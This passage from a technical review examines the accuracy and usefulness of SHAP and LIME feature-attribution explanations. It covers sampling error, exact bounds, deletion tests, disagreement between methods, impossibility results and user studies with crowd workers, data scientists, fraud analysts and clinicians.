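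Choosing masks this way takes extra computation. In their tests, with a budget of several thousand masks, it gave a lower average error than the fixed rules in the same total time when computing a single value of v(S) took at least about a tenth of a second. A model that takes a thousandth of a second per row needs that long with 100 background rows.

### The case for permutation sampling

The main alternative to the regression is permutation sampling, which uses the definition of the Shapley value as an average over feature orders. It draws a random order, switches the features on one at a time and records how much each one adds to the model's output. The paired version also goes through the same order in reverse. For the loan applicant, the order A, B, C gives contributions of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20 for A, B and C respectively, and the reverse order gives 0.30, 0 and 0.20, again listed for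 A, B and C. The averages, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.20, are the exact Shapley values.

Mayer and Wüthrich proved that permutation sampling gives exact scores from a single feature order and its reverse if features interact at most in pairs. This matches their result for paired KernelSHAP. If a model is a sum of parts that use separate groups of features, permutation sampling also gives each group's exact total score after a single order. KernelSHAP does not guarantee this, because its regression can spread errors from one group to another.

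They illustrate the difference with a function of five features in which the first two never interact with the other three. The exact score of the first feature is −0.815. One order of the features and its reverse gave this value, while paired KernelSHAP with 100 random samples gave −0.859. For the other three features, whose exact scores are −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78, the single pair of orders gave −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34. The total of the three is correct, but the individual scores are far off, and estimating them accurately requires many more orders.

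Permutation sampling is also unbiased, and its standard error is easy to calculate because the estimate is an average of independent draws. If a feature's results have a standard deviation of 0.03 over 36 pairs of orders, the standard error is 0.03/√36 = 0.005.

Permutation sampling, however, needs many model calls. With 30 features, an order and its reverse require 58 masks, so the library's default budget allows only 36 such pairs. Each output also enters the scores of at most two features, whereas the regression uses it for all of them. In a test with ten features, Mayer and Wüthrich found that permutation sampling had much smaller errors for the same number of draws but larger errors for the same number of model calls. In the table above, its errors are three to eight times those of Leverage SHAP. Permutation sampling makes sense when model calls take little compute and the user wants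 a simple error estimate, or when the model is likely to consist of separate parts.

### Exact bounds for neural networks

A standard error measures the typical error of an estimate. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) instead computes limits within which a feature's Shapley value must lie. This method needs the neural network's weights, so it doesn't work on a black box.

It builds on bound propagation, a technique for proving that a network behaves safely. Given a range for every input, the technique works out a range for the results of the first layer, then of the second, and so on up to the output. The true output can't lie outside the final range, though the range may be wider than necessary. To bound the Shapley value of feature i, the method proceeds as follows:

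1. **Start with all sets of the other features as one group.** Bound propagation gives a lowest and a highest value for what feature i adds to any set in the group.
2. **Split a group.** Choose another feature and separate the sets that contain it from those that don't. Compute new limits for each part.
3. **Add up.** Multiply each group's limits by the group's total weight in the Shapley formula. If s features have been used to define the group and its sets contain r of them, the weight is 1/[(s + 1) · C(s, r)].
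4. **Repeat** until the lower and upper limits are close enough.

Suppose the bank's classifier were a neural network and the limits were as tight as possible. Debt adds between 0 and 0.20 to any set, so its score must lie in that range. The method then splits the sets by income. Debt always adds 0 to sets without income and 0.20 to sets with it. Each group has a weight of 1/2, so debt's score is exactly 0.10, and the method doesn't need to split the sets by payment history.

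The limits always meet eventually, but in the worst case the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of features. The method is fast when a few splits make the network nearly linear within each group. Boetius and colleagues report that it handles orders of magnitude more sets than earlier exact methods could. It can also compute exact scores for testing estimators on neural networks, which were unavailable in most earlier tests.

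### What to report with the scores

The SHAP library's documentation describes KernelSHAP's output as a list of estimated scores without standard errors. Readers can judge these scores only if the user also reports the number of masks, the number of background rows and the method for choosing them, the random seed, the library version, and the lasso setting.

None of these details shows how accurate the scores are, so users also need an error estimate, which the batch method above provides. Users who don't want to code that method can run the explanation with ten different seeds and report the mean and standard error of each score. "Income 0.20 ± 0.01, debt 0.10 ± 0.01" is more informative than "income 0.2037, debt 0.0981".

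The scores must add up to a fixed total, so if one is too high, others must be too low. The errors in two scores therefore tend to go in opposite directions, which makes the difference between them less certain than if the errors were independent. With three features and equal standard errors of 0.01, the standard error of the difference is 0.017, rather than 0.014 for independent errors. The safest way to estimate it is to calculate the difference in each run and see how much it varies.

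The error from sampling masks is also separate from the error due to the background data. If a random sample of 100 background rows contributes a standard error of 0.02, as in the earlier example, cutting the mask error from 0.005 to 0.001 takes 25 times as many masks and barely reduces the total error. Using those extra model calls for more background rows would lower the total by more.

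## Do the scores identify the features a model uses?

More masks and more background rows make a score more precise, but a precise score may still not answer the reader's question. KernelSHAP's exact scores for the loan example show how three readings of an explanation can come apart:

- Does the surrogate reproduce the model's outputs? Only partly. It is 0.10 too high for four of the eight masks.
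- Do high scores mark features that the model uses? Yes. The model uses income, debt and payment history, and all three have positive scores.
- Do the scores say what would happen if a feature changed? No. Debt has a score of 0.10, but withholding it lowers the approval probability by 0.20, and neither number tells the applicant what paying off half of the debt would do.

A test of one of these readings says little about the other two.

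### Models with a known answer

Nobody knows for certain which features a large neural network uses for a given prediction, so researchers test explainers on models simple enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs. They had 2,000 reviews of each product, of which they kept 400 for testing. Each model used at most ten words for any one review. LIME, with 15,000 samples, listed ten words per test review. On average, it found over 90% of the words the model used, for both kinds of model and both products.

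A simpler method, which removes the most influential words one at a time until the predicted class changes, did much worse on the decision trees because deleting a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged. LIME deletes many words at once, so it can detect words that matter only together.

The 90% figure is recall, the share of the words the classifier used that LIME found. It doesn't measure whether LIME gave those words coefficients of the right size or sign. The logistic regression also suits LIME particularly well, because it adds up word weights before converting the total to a probability.

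The same paper also tests whether the coefficients predict the effect of deleting words. The researchers marked a random quarter of all words as untrustworthy and called a prediction untrustworthy if it changed when they removed those words. They then tried to reach the same verdict from the explanation alone, by subtracting the coefficients of the marked words. LIME's verdicts were more accurate than those of three other methods for all four types of classifier. This supports the third reading for word deletions, but not for other changes to a text.

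A later test was much less favourable. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, used artificial models that switch between two formulas. The simplest has six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0, and x₃ + x₄ if x₆ > 0

For an instance with x₆ ≤ 0, the right features are x₁ and x₂. The switch x₆ doesn't count either way. The other two models replace the sums with curved functions or products of two features. The table gives the average share of right features among each method's top choices over 50 runs.

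| Method | Sums | Curved functions | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |

R-LOCO, Amoukou and Brunel's own method, measures how much worse one can predict the output without each feature, groups instances with similar losses, and reports the average loss in the group. Shapley values and LIME gave each unimportant feature an average of 6% to 12% of the total attribution, depending on the model.

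These stray scores are easy to explain for the model with sums. Take an instance with x₆ ≤ 0. If x₃ comes before the switch in an order, the formula is still unknown, so x₃ adds half its value. If it comes after the switch, it adds nothing, so its Shapley value is x₃/4. Similarly, x₁ adds x₁/2 before the switch and x₁ after it, which averages to 3x₁/4. Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version for models made of linear pieces, which include many neural networks.

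But this formula does not explain a rate as low as 41%. An inactive feature outranks an active one only if its value is more than three times as far from zero. For random instances, one can calculate that exact Shapley values would fill about 80% of the top two places correctly. Something besides the averaging in the theorem must also have contributed to the reported rates.

It is also debatable whether x₃ should score zero. The model uses x₃ on the other side of the switch, and the Shapley value includes comparisons in which the switch is unknown. To see only what the model does on this side, one can keep x₆ fixed and explain the remaining features.

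### Deletion tests

Most models have no known correct explanation to compare against, so benchmarks often use deletion tests. These tests replace the features that an explanation ranks highest with neutral values, such as column averages, and measure how much the model's output changes. A large change counts as evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model.

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) applied two such tests to 32 datasets and three types of model (logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees). They compared LIME and KernelSHAP with feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and uses the change in output as the score. One test measured the correlation between the scores and the changes in the output, where 1 is best. For instances that all the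 models classified correctly, the average correlation ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 for ablation, 0.28 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP, and −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME, depending on the models' accuracy.

Ablation does well because the test repeats ablation's own procedure, as Pereira and colleagues acknowledge. In the loan example, the drops from removing one feature at a time (0.30, 0.20 and 0.20) are also the ablation scores, so their correlation is 1. KernelSHAP's scores (0.20, 0.10 and 0.20) are the exact Shapley values, but their correlation with the drops is only 0.50. KernelSHAP does worse on the test because it divides the interaction between income and debt, as it is supposed to.

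The settings matter too. Pereira and colleagues gave KernelSHAP 200 samples per explanation. The SHAP library's default for 93 features, the average in their datasets, is 2,234, so sampling error probably lowered KernelSHAP's results. They also gave LIME a very narrow kernel, which puts most of the weight on samples close to the input being explained. Two of the three types of model consist of trees, whose output is flat over short distances, so the output changed little across those samples.

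In their other test, which deletes features in order of importance, the three methods' averages never differed by more than about 0.04, even though the first deletion test showed large differences between the same explanations.

A more basic weakness is that deletion tests query the model on the same kind of artificial input as the explainers do. The earlier model, for example, gave a bonus when age and life stage contradicted each other, which led KernelSHAP to overrate life stage. A deletion test that replaces only life stage can also trigger this bonus, which no real applicant would receive, and so confirm the inflated score. Agreement between the explainer and the test may only mean that both measured how the model responds to applicants who could not exist.

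Some researchers avoid artificial inputs by retraining the model without the top features and measuring the loss of accuracy. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people often use these explainers where they have no access to the underlying model. Retraining also produces a new model, which may rely on a correlated feature instead of the missing one, so accuracy may fall little even if the original model depended heavily on the missing feature.

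A model's owner can also deliberately make explanations misrepresent the model, so an auditor shouldn't rely on them alone.

### How often LIME and KernelSHAP disagree

If both methods identified the features a model uses, their results would be similar. Krishna and colleagues compared them with each other and with four methods that use gradients. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 said that the sizes of scores from different methods aren't comparable. They therefore compared which features each method ranked highest, in what order, and with which sign.

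LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images. The model was ResNet-18, a standard image network, and both methods used the same outlined regions as features. On average, 95% of the top regions were on both methods' lists, 92% were on both with the same sign, and 85% were in the same position. The rank correlation over all regions was 0.90.

For news articles, the researchers compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. Most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of them in the same position. LIME's rank correlation with other methods was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4. On tabular data, the methods disagreed more about credit applicants, who were described by 20 features, than about defendants, who were described by seven. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple instances, meaning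 that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders.

Sampling noise can't explain much of this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues used either enough samples for the scores to settle or far more than earlier work had recommended. The methods were converging on different numbers. Sarpong and Commey reach the same diagnosis in their 2026 survey, tracing many disagreements to the choice of value function, reference data or perturbations. They argue that it is usually ill-posed to ask which explanation is correct.

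The image results fit the earlier comparison of the two kernels, in which LIME's image coefficients come close to the Shapley values unless three or more features interact. When both methods use the same regions and the same fill, their scores differ little. For tables, the two methods measure different things even when the model is linear. This is why an income of 69,000 got −0.015 from LIME and +0.015 from KernelSHAP in the earlier example, though a reader who saw only a red bar and a blue bar would think one of the methods had failed.

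Two methods that fill in missing features in the same way can agree because they share the same distortion, so agreement alone doesn't show that the scores identify the features the model uses.

### Whether a score predicts the effect of a change

People who receive an explanation often want to know what to change. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that Shapley values are poorly suited to this. In one of their examples, a model outputs 2 − (x − 1)², and its only feature, x, follows a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0, so for a person with x = 1, whose output is 2, x gets a score of +2. The output peaks at x = 1, so any change to x would lower it, but the person might take the positive score to mean that a higher x would raise it.

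In another example, the output is the product of several independent features, each with mean zero. If any feature is unknown, the average output is zero, so v(S) is zero for every set except the full one, and all features get equal scores. If three features have the values 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/3. But adding 0.1 to the smallest value doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the largest raises it by only 1%.

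The equal scores are defensible, because replacing any factor of the product with its average brings the output to zero. They correctly describe the gap between the model's output for this input and its average output, but not the effect of small changes to the inputs. Kumar and colleagues would answer that the average output is an odd baseline, since there may be no input that produces it.

They also show that scores depend on how the features are listed. Suppose the bank stores the applicant's debt twice, in pounds and in pence. With conditional filling, either column reveals the other. Income's score then rises from 0.20 to 0.233 and debt's total falls from 0.10 to 0.067 (0.033 per column), even though the bank's decisions haven't changed. Treating the two columns as one feature restores the original scores, but the user has to know that they belong together.

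Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalize such examples in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, with a theorem about methods that have two properties. First, the scores add up to the gap between the model's output and the background average. Second, in a model without interactions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's part of the model. Exact Shapley values have both properties. LIME's scores generally don't add up to that gap, so the theorem doesn't cover LIME.

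Suppose two banks look only at income. Both give an applicant who earns 52,000 a probability of 0.80, and both average 0.60 over the same background data, so income scores +0.20 at both banks. Between 47,000 and 57,000, however, the probability rises with income at one bank and falls at the other. The averages can still be equal because the outputs for people outside this range can differ enough to compensate. The applicant therefore can't tell from the score which bank they are dealing with.

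The theorem extends this to many features. For any behaviour near the instance and any score, there is a model that has both. The proof requires some background data outside the range of interest and a class of models, such as neural networks, flexible enough to behave differently inside and outside that range. In the worst case, a user who tries to tell two behaviours apart from the score alone does no better than by flipping a coin, because the chances of recognising each behaviour add up to at most 1.

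Training doesn't produce arbitrary models, so a worst case might never occur in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and tested explanations for 20 instances per network. They moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and queried the model on 20 altered copies. They then used the score to predict which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, and checked both predictions against the query results.

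SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. On tables, the researchers ran KernelSHAP with 100 background rows and 500 masks. LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on tables, but not reliably. Their version of LIME draws values close to the instance and fits a slope to them, which suits the task. The library's default for tables records only bins, so it wouldn't have this advantage. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to guessing.

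These findings count against using KernelSHAP to predict how small changes in the input affect the model's output. They don't show that its scores are wrong as explanations of why a prediction differs from the background average. Bilodeau and colleagues also note that the problem disappears for linear models, where most methods recover the model correctly.

They advise deciding on the question first and then querying the model directly. An applicant who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help needs the model's output for a few higher incomes, which takes far fewer calls than a KernelSHAP explanation. Questions about many features at once take more calls. In one of their examples, detecting whether a model is sensitive to small changes in any of ten pixels takes about 20,000.

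Bilodeau and colleagues assume a flexible class of models when they show the limits of attribution. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can also fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

### Features that could not have changed the outcome

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, define relevance logically. They look for sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and keep only the sets that lose this guarantee if any feature is removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that irrelevant features can have non-zero Shapley values and even rank above relevant ones, while relevant features can have a value of zero.

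An example with two features is enough to show the conflict. Suppose a bank asks applicants whether they have a guarantor and whether they already have a loan. It rejects only those with a loan and no guarantor, so the output is 0 for them and 1 for everyone else. The two answers are independent, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. The applicant whose decision we want to explain has both a guarantor and a loan, so the bank approves.

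| What is known | Possible outputs | Average, v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3/4 |
| has a guarantor | 1, 1 | 1 |
| has a loan | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| has both | 1 | 1 |

The guarantor alone guarantees approval, so the loan is irrelevant in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense. The Shapley values are

guarantor: ½ × (1 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 1/2) = 3/8

loan: ½ × (1/2 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 1) = −1/8

They add up to the required 1/4, but the loan counts against the applicant, although it made no difference to the decision.

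The loan's score is negative because learning about the loan lowers the chance of approval from 3/4 to 1/2 while the guarantor is unknown. Once the guarantor is known, the loan changes nothing. The Shapley value averages these two effects to give −1/8, whereas the logical definition depends only on what is enough to secure this outcome. The logical answer is more useful to an applicant who wants to know why the bank said yes, and the Shapley value to an auditor who wants to know whether the bank ever holds existing loans against people.

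LIME doesn't reliably identify the relevant features either. With equal weights, it gives the same scores, 3/8 and −1/8. With a very narrow kernel, it gives the guarantor 1/2 and the loan 0, which agrees with the logical definition here. But when either of two features would be enough, as in the earlier (1 OR 1) example, the narrow kernel gives both features zero even though both are relevant.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of features, so the conflict isn't limited to tiny examples. Neither result shows how often it arises in trained models. Huang and Marques-Silva suggest listing all the minimal guaranteeing sets and basing a score on them. This would always give irrelevant features a score of zero, but they concede that it would be difficult to compute for complex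 models.

They also found that the SHAP software's rankings almost never matched those given by exact Shapley values. But their exact values assume that all inputs are equally likely, so background data in which some inputs are more common than others would produce a mismatch even without sampling error.

### Reading scores as facts about the world

Even scores that describe a model perfectly may not show what causes the outcome it predicts. A bank's model might predict default from the number of calls an applicant gets from debt collectors, and KernelSHAP would correctly give that feature a high score. Blocking the calls would lower the predicted risk without making the applicant more likely to repay.

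Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. By their count, 42.5% treated the scores as evidence about relationships in the data, for example about what makes customers leave. The share in leading journals was 16.1%.

To see how risky this is, they generated 81 artificial datasets of 5,000 rows each, with known rules for the outcome. They trained the most accurate model they could find for each dataset and compared its explanations with the rules. They checked whether the scores correctly implied which way the outcome would move when a feature changed, and whether they ranked the features in the right order. Both methods did well on average, and SHAP did better than LIME. But on some datasets LIME's directions were right only about half the time, no better than guessing, and the correlation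 between SHAP's ranking and the true one fell to about 0.5.

More accurate models gave better explanations of the data. For every five percentage points of accuracy, SHAP's share of correct directions rose by about ten points. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct explanation of the data, because equally accurate models can rely on different features, especially when features are correlated. Wang and colleagues trained ten models per dataset with accuracies within three points of one another. In one dataset, a feature ranked first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another. Both rankings could be faithful to their models, but at most one could match the true order of importance in the data.

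Comparing the rankings from equally accurate models may be a useful check. In the simulations, when these models had similar rankings, the rankings also tended to be close to the truth. The correlation between the two kinds of agreement was 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. The check worked much less well for directions, where the correlations were 0.33 for SHAP and 0.22 for LIME.

In these simulations, changing a feature changes the outcome, but in real data a feature may predict the outcome only because both have a common cause, as with the calls from debt collectors. The calls could get similar scores in ten models trained on the same data, and all ten scores could be misleading about what would help the applicant. Sarpong and Commey note that scores describe causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and data rarely satisfy. Marginal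 filling doesn't solve this problem, because it changes the model's inputs and not the applicant's circumstances. Wang and colleagues recommend using the scores to propose hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by other means.

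## Do the explanations help people?

A score can describe a model correctly and still be useless to the person reading it. Researchers have tested whether explanations change people's trust in a model or help them predict its outputs, find its faults or make better decisions. An explanation can have one of these effects without the others, and more trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy.

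### Choosing which explanations to show

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted people to be able to judge a whole classifier from its explanations without reading thousands of them. Their method, submodular pick, selects a few instances whose explanations together cover the most important features.

1. **Explain every instance.** Run LIME on each one and put the absolute values of the coefficients in a table, with a row for each instance and a column for each feature.
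2. **Score the features.** A feature's importance is the square root of its column total, so features that appear in many explanations score high.
3. **Pick instances one at a time.** The coverage of a set of instances is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of their explanations. At each step, add the instance that raises coverage the most.

Here is an invented example with three newsgroup posts.

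| | "host" | "posting" | "edu" | "God" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Post 2 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Post 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Importance** | **0.6** | **0.4** | **0.3** | **0.5** |

Submodular pick starts with post 2, because the words in its explanation have a total importance of 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.3. It then skips post 1, which would add nothing because post 2 already covers both words in its explanation, and picks post 3. A reader who saw only posts 1 and 2 would not learn that the classifier also uses "God".

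Finding the best set of instances is too slow for large datasets. But coverage is submodular, meaning that an instance adds less the more instances one has already picked, so greedy selection always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues left images for later work because a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin first tested LIME on simulated users. They added ten artificial features to the review data. These features helped predict the class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests with nearly equal validation accuracy but test accuracy that differed by at least five percentage points. The simulated user distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in the explanations and chose the forest with fewer predictions that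 depended on those features.

Over 800 runs, the simulated user chose the better forest more often with LIME than with the simpler method that removes words one at a time. Submodular pick helped most when the user saw few explanations. But a simulated user never overlooks a suspicious feature, so this test shows only that the explanations contained the information needed to choose the better forest.

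### Crowd workers and the newsgroup classifiers

The first experiment with real people used the classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism partly by their headers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on the original test set | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
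| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by the test set would choose the wrong classifier. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. They saw both classifiers' explanations for six posts side by side, with up to six words per explanation, and said which classifier they thought would do better in the real world.

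The experiment had four conditions with 100 people each, combining explanations from either LIME or the word-removal method with posts chosen either by submodular pick or at random. People were good at finding the better classifier in all four. They did better with LIME than with word removal, and much better with submodular pick than with random posts.

No group saw the posts without explanations, but Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes made on the same newsgroup data and didn't notice the data's serious problems. This suggests that the posts alone would not have been enough to reveal those problems.

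In a second experiment, workers repaired the original classifier. Ten people each saw explanations of ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had marked, and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people. After a third round they had 250 classifiers.

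Average accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers never saw those pages. It improved more with submodular pick than with random posts. People removed about 200 words over the three rounds with submodular pick and 157 with random posts. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average, so repairing a classifier took about 11 minutes of human work. No group chose words from a plain list of the most frequent ones, so we don't know how much of the improvement depended on LIME.

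### The husky and the wolf

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad image classifier. They trained a logistic regression on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators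 read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had identified the snow or background as a possible feature.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on their second look even without LIME, and hearing the same questions again may have hinted that their first answers were wrong. The increase from 12 to 25 is big enough that the explanations probably account for much of it, but the study didn't measure how much.

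The students also judged only a bad classifier, so trusting it less was the right response. Without a good classifier for comparison, the study couldn't show whether explanations help people tell good classifiers from bad ones.

### Agreement with human intuition

Lundberg and Lee instead tested whether people divide credit as SHAP does. They gave 30 people the earlier sickness example, in which a patient with both fever and cough scores 2 but a patient with only one of them scores 5. Another 52 people read about three men who together earned money based on their best individual score in a quiz. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they earned $5.

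The Shapley values for the quiz are $3, $2 and $0. The first two men share $4, which either could have earned alone, and the first man gets the remaining dollar. Scoring each man by the loss from removing him would give $1, $0 and $0. Lundberg and Lee found that people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. But they published only the most common answer to each story, which could hide a lot of disagreement.

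Such agreement doesn't show that the scores are useful. The participants knew the whole rule before they divided the credit, whereas the user of a black box has the scores and wants to learn the rule. In the sickness example, giving each symptom +1 seems fair, but someone who saw only those numbers would wrongly expect the sickness score to fall if the cough went away.

A useful explanation may even have to contradict intuition. The wolf explanation was informative because it highlighted snow where people expected an animal.

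### Predicting what a model will do

Asking people to predict a model's outputs after they have seen explanations tests their understanding more directly. Hase and Bansal (2020) used two versions of this test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its prediction and explanation, then predict the output after a change to that input.

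The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They worked with LIME or one of four other kinds of explanation, on either film reviews or census records that a model sorted by income. Everyone predicted the model's output before and after seeing the explanations. In the forward test, the test questions used different examples from the ones explained, because LIME displays a predicted output, which would have given the answer away. The model was wrong on half the examples, so people couldn't succeed by guessing the true class.

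| Data | Average accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 70.7% | +11.3 points | +2.4 to +20.1 |
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 points | −8.6 to +10.6 |

LIME on census records was the only clear success among the ten combinations of method and data. Practice alone probably doesn't explain it, since the other methods changed accuracy by between −1.9 and +5.3 points. But with ten independent comparisons, chance would produce at least one result this strong about 13% of the time, so the finding needs to be replicated.

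One of the film reviews shows how LIME can fail at this task. The model rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive. LIME's surrogate had a constant of 0.91, and its five words all had coefficients smaller than 0.04, so none of them seemed important. Yet replacing three of those words made the prediction negative. LIME had measured the effect of removing words, and one of the replacements was "devoid", which occurred in none of its samples.

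The students gave LIME the highest average rating on both census records (5.4 out of 7) and reviews (4.8). But their ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they answered correctly, so asking people whether an explanation is good is a poor way to find out whether it helps.

Because studies with people are expensive, some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cautions that these models can predict the classifier's output without using the explanations, in which case a correct prediction doesn't show whether the explanation helped.

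### Data scientists looking for faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model trained on census data that contained planted faults. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature and is simple enough to read directly. The SHAP scores came from a fast routine for tree models instead of KernelSHAP, but the charts are the same kind.

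For one of the faults, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, which made the predictions spike at 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed a problem. One user of the additive model saw the spike, could not explain it, and decided that it made sense. Only one participant noticed that a column contained three names for federal employees. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six faults, although they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

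Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw genuine charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The rearranged charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. Across all conditions, about two thirds gave the model a high rating for deployment, and few voiced suspicion about the data, the model or the tool.

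These results show that a tool's popularity and polished charts can themselves create trust. Some participants said they trusted SHAP because it was publicly available and widely used. Every participant had one of the two tools, so the results don't show whether people would have found more faults without one.

Experience affects how people use the charts. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists who used SHAP to explore data on the Titanic's passengers. The novices let the charts guide them and risked relying on them too much, while the experts began with their own hypotheses and consulted the charts selectively. On ten questions about the model's outputs, novices scored 80.9% and experts 74.2%. The gap is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance, but there is no sign here that the experts were more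 cautious because they read the charts more accurately.

### Fraud analysts with real transactions

Two experiments tested explanations on professionals doing their own job. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues worked with three fraud analysts who review online payments when a retailer's model is unsure about them. The analysts first saw only the transaction data. The researchers then added the model's risk score, and finally the six features with the largest attributions. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. Both studies used LIME and TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models.

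| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
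| Data, score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In 2021, seeing the model's score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Adding explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but that gain was not statistically significant, and the analysts were still most accurate without any help from the model.

Half of the transactions in the 2021 study were fraudulent, compared with 15% in reality. Analysts used to the real rate may have approved too many of them. The 2022 study used the real rate and more transactions per condition, and analysts could pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. It also added two placebo explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

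Accuracy is a poor measure at the real fraud rate, because approving every transaction would be 85% accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured the revenue lost through mistakes as a share of possible revenue, counting a missed fraud as more costly than a blocked legitimate customer. LIME had the highest accuracy in 2022 but also the highest losses.

None of the explanations significantly reduced the losses compared with the score alone, and the real ones did no better than the placebos. TreeSHAP added 16 seconds to the average decision. The analysts nevertheless felt more confident, and were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME compared with 24% with the score alone, although they passed on about as many cases as before.

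With only three analysts, neither study can settle whether the explanations help. Both also presented the conditions in a fixed order, so the effect of the explanations is mixed with the effect of practice. The second study is still the better guide to this job, and its placebos make it hard to attribute any benefit to the explanations' content.

### Clinicians

Recent medical studies have mostly measured trust and preferences, and neither of the two described here shows that patients got better treatment. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) reports a controlled study in which 63 surgeons and physicians prescribed blood products before operations. Explanations in formats designed for clinicians scored higher than raw SHAP charts for acceptance, trust and usability. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) reports a pilot study in which ten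 clinicians gave a rating of 4.5 out of 5 to SHAP charts that summarise a whole dataset, while LIME drew criticism as too abstract to use without training.

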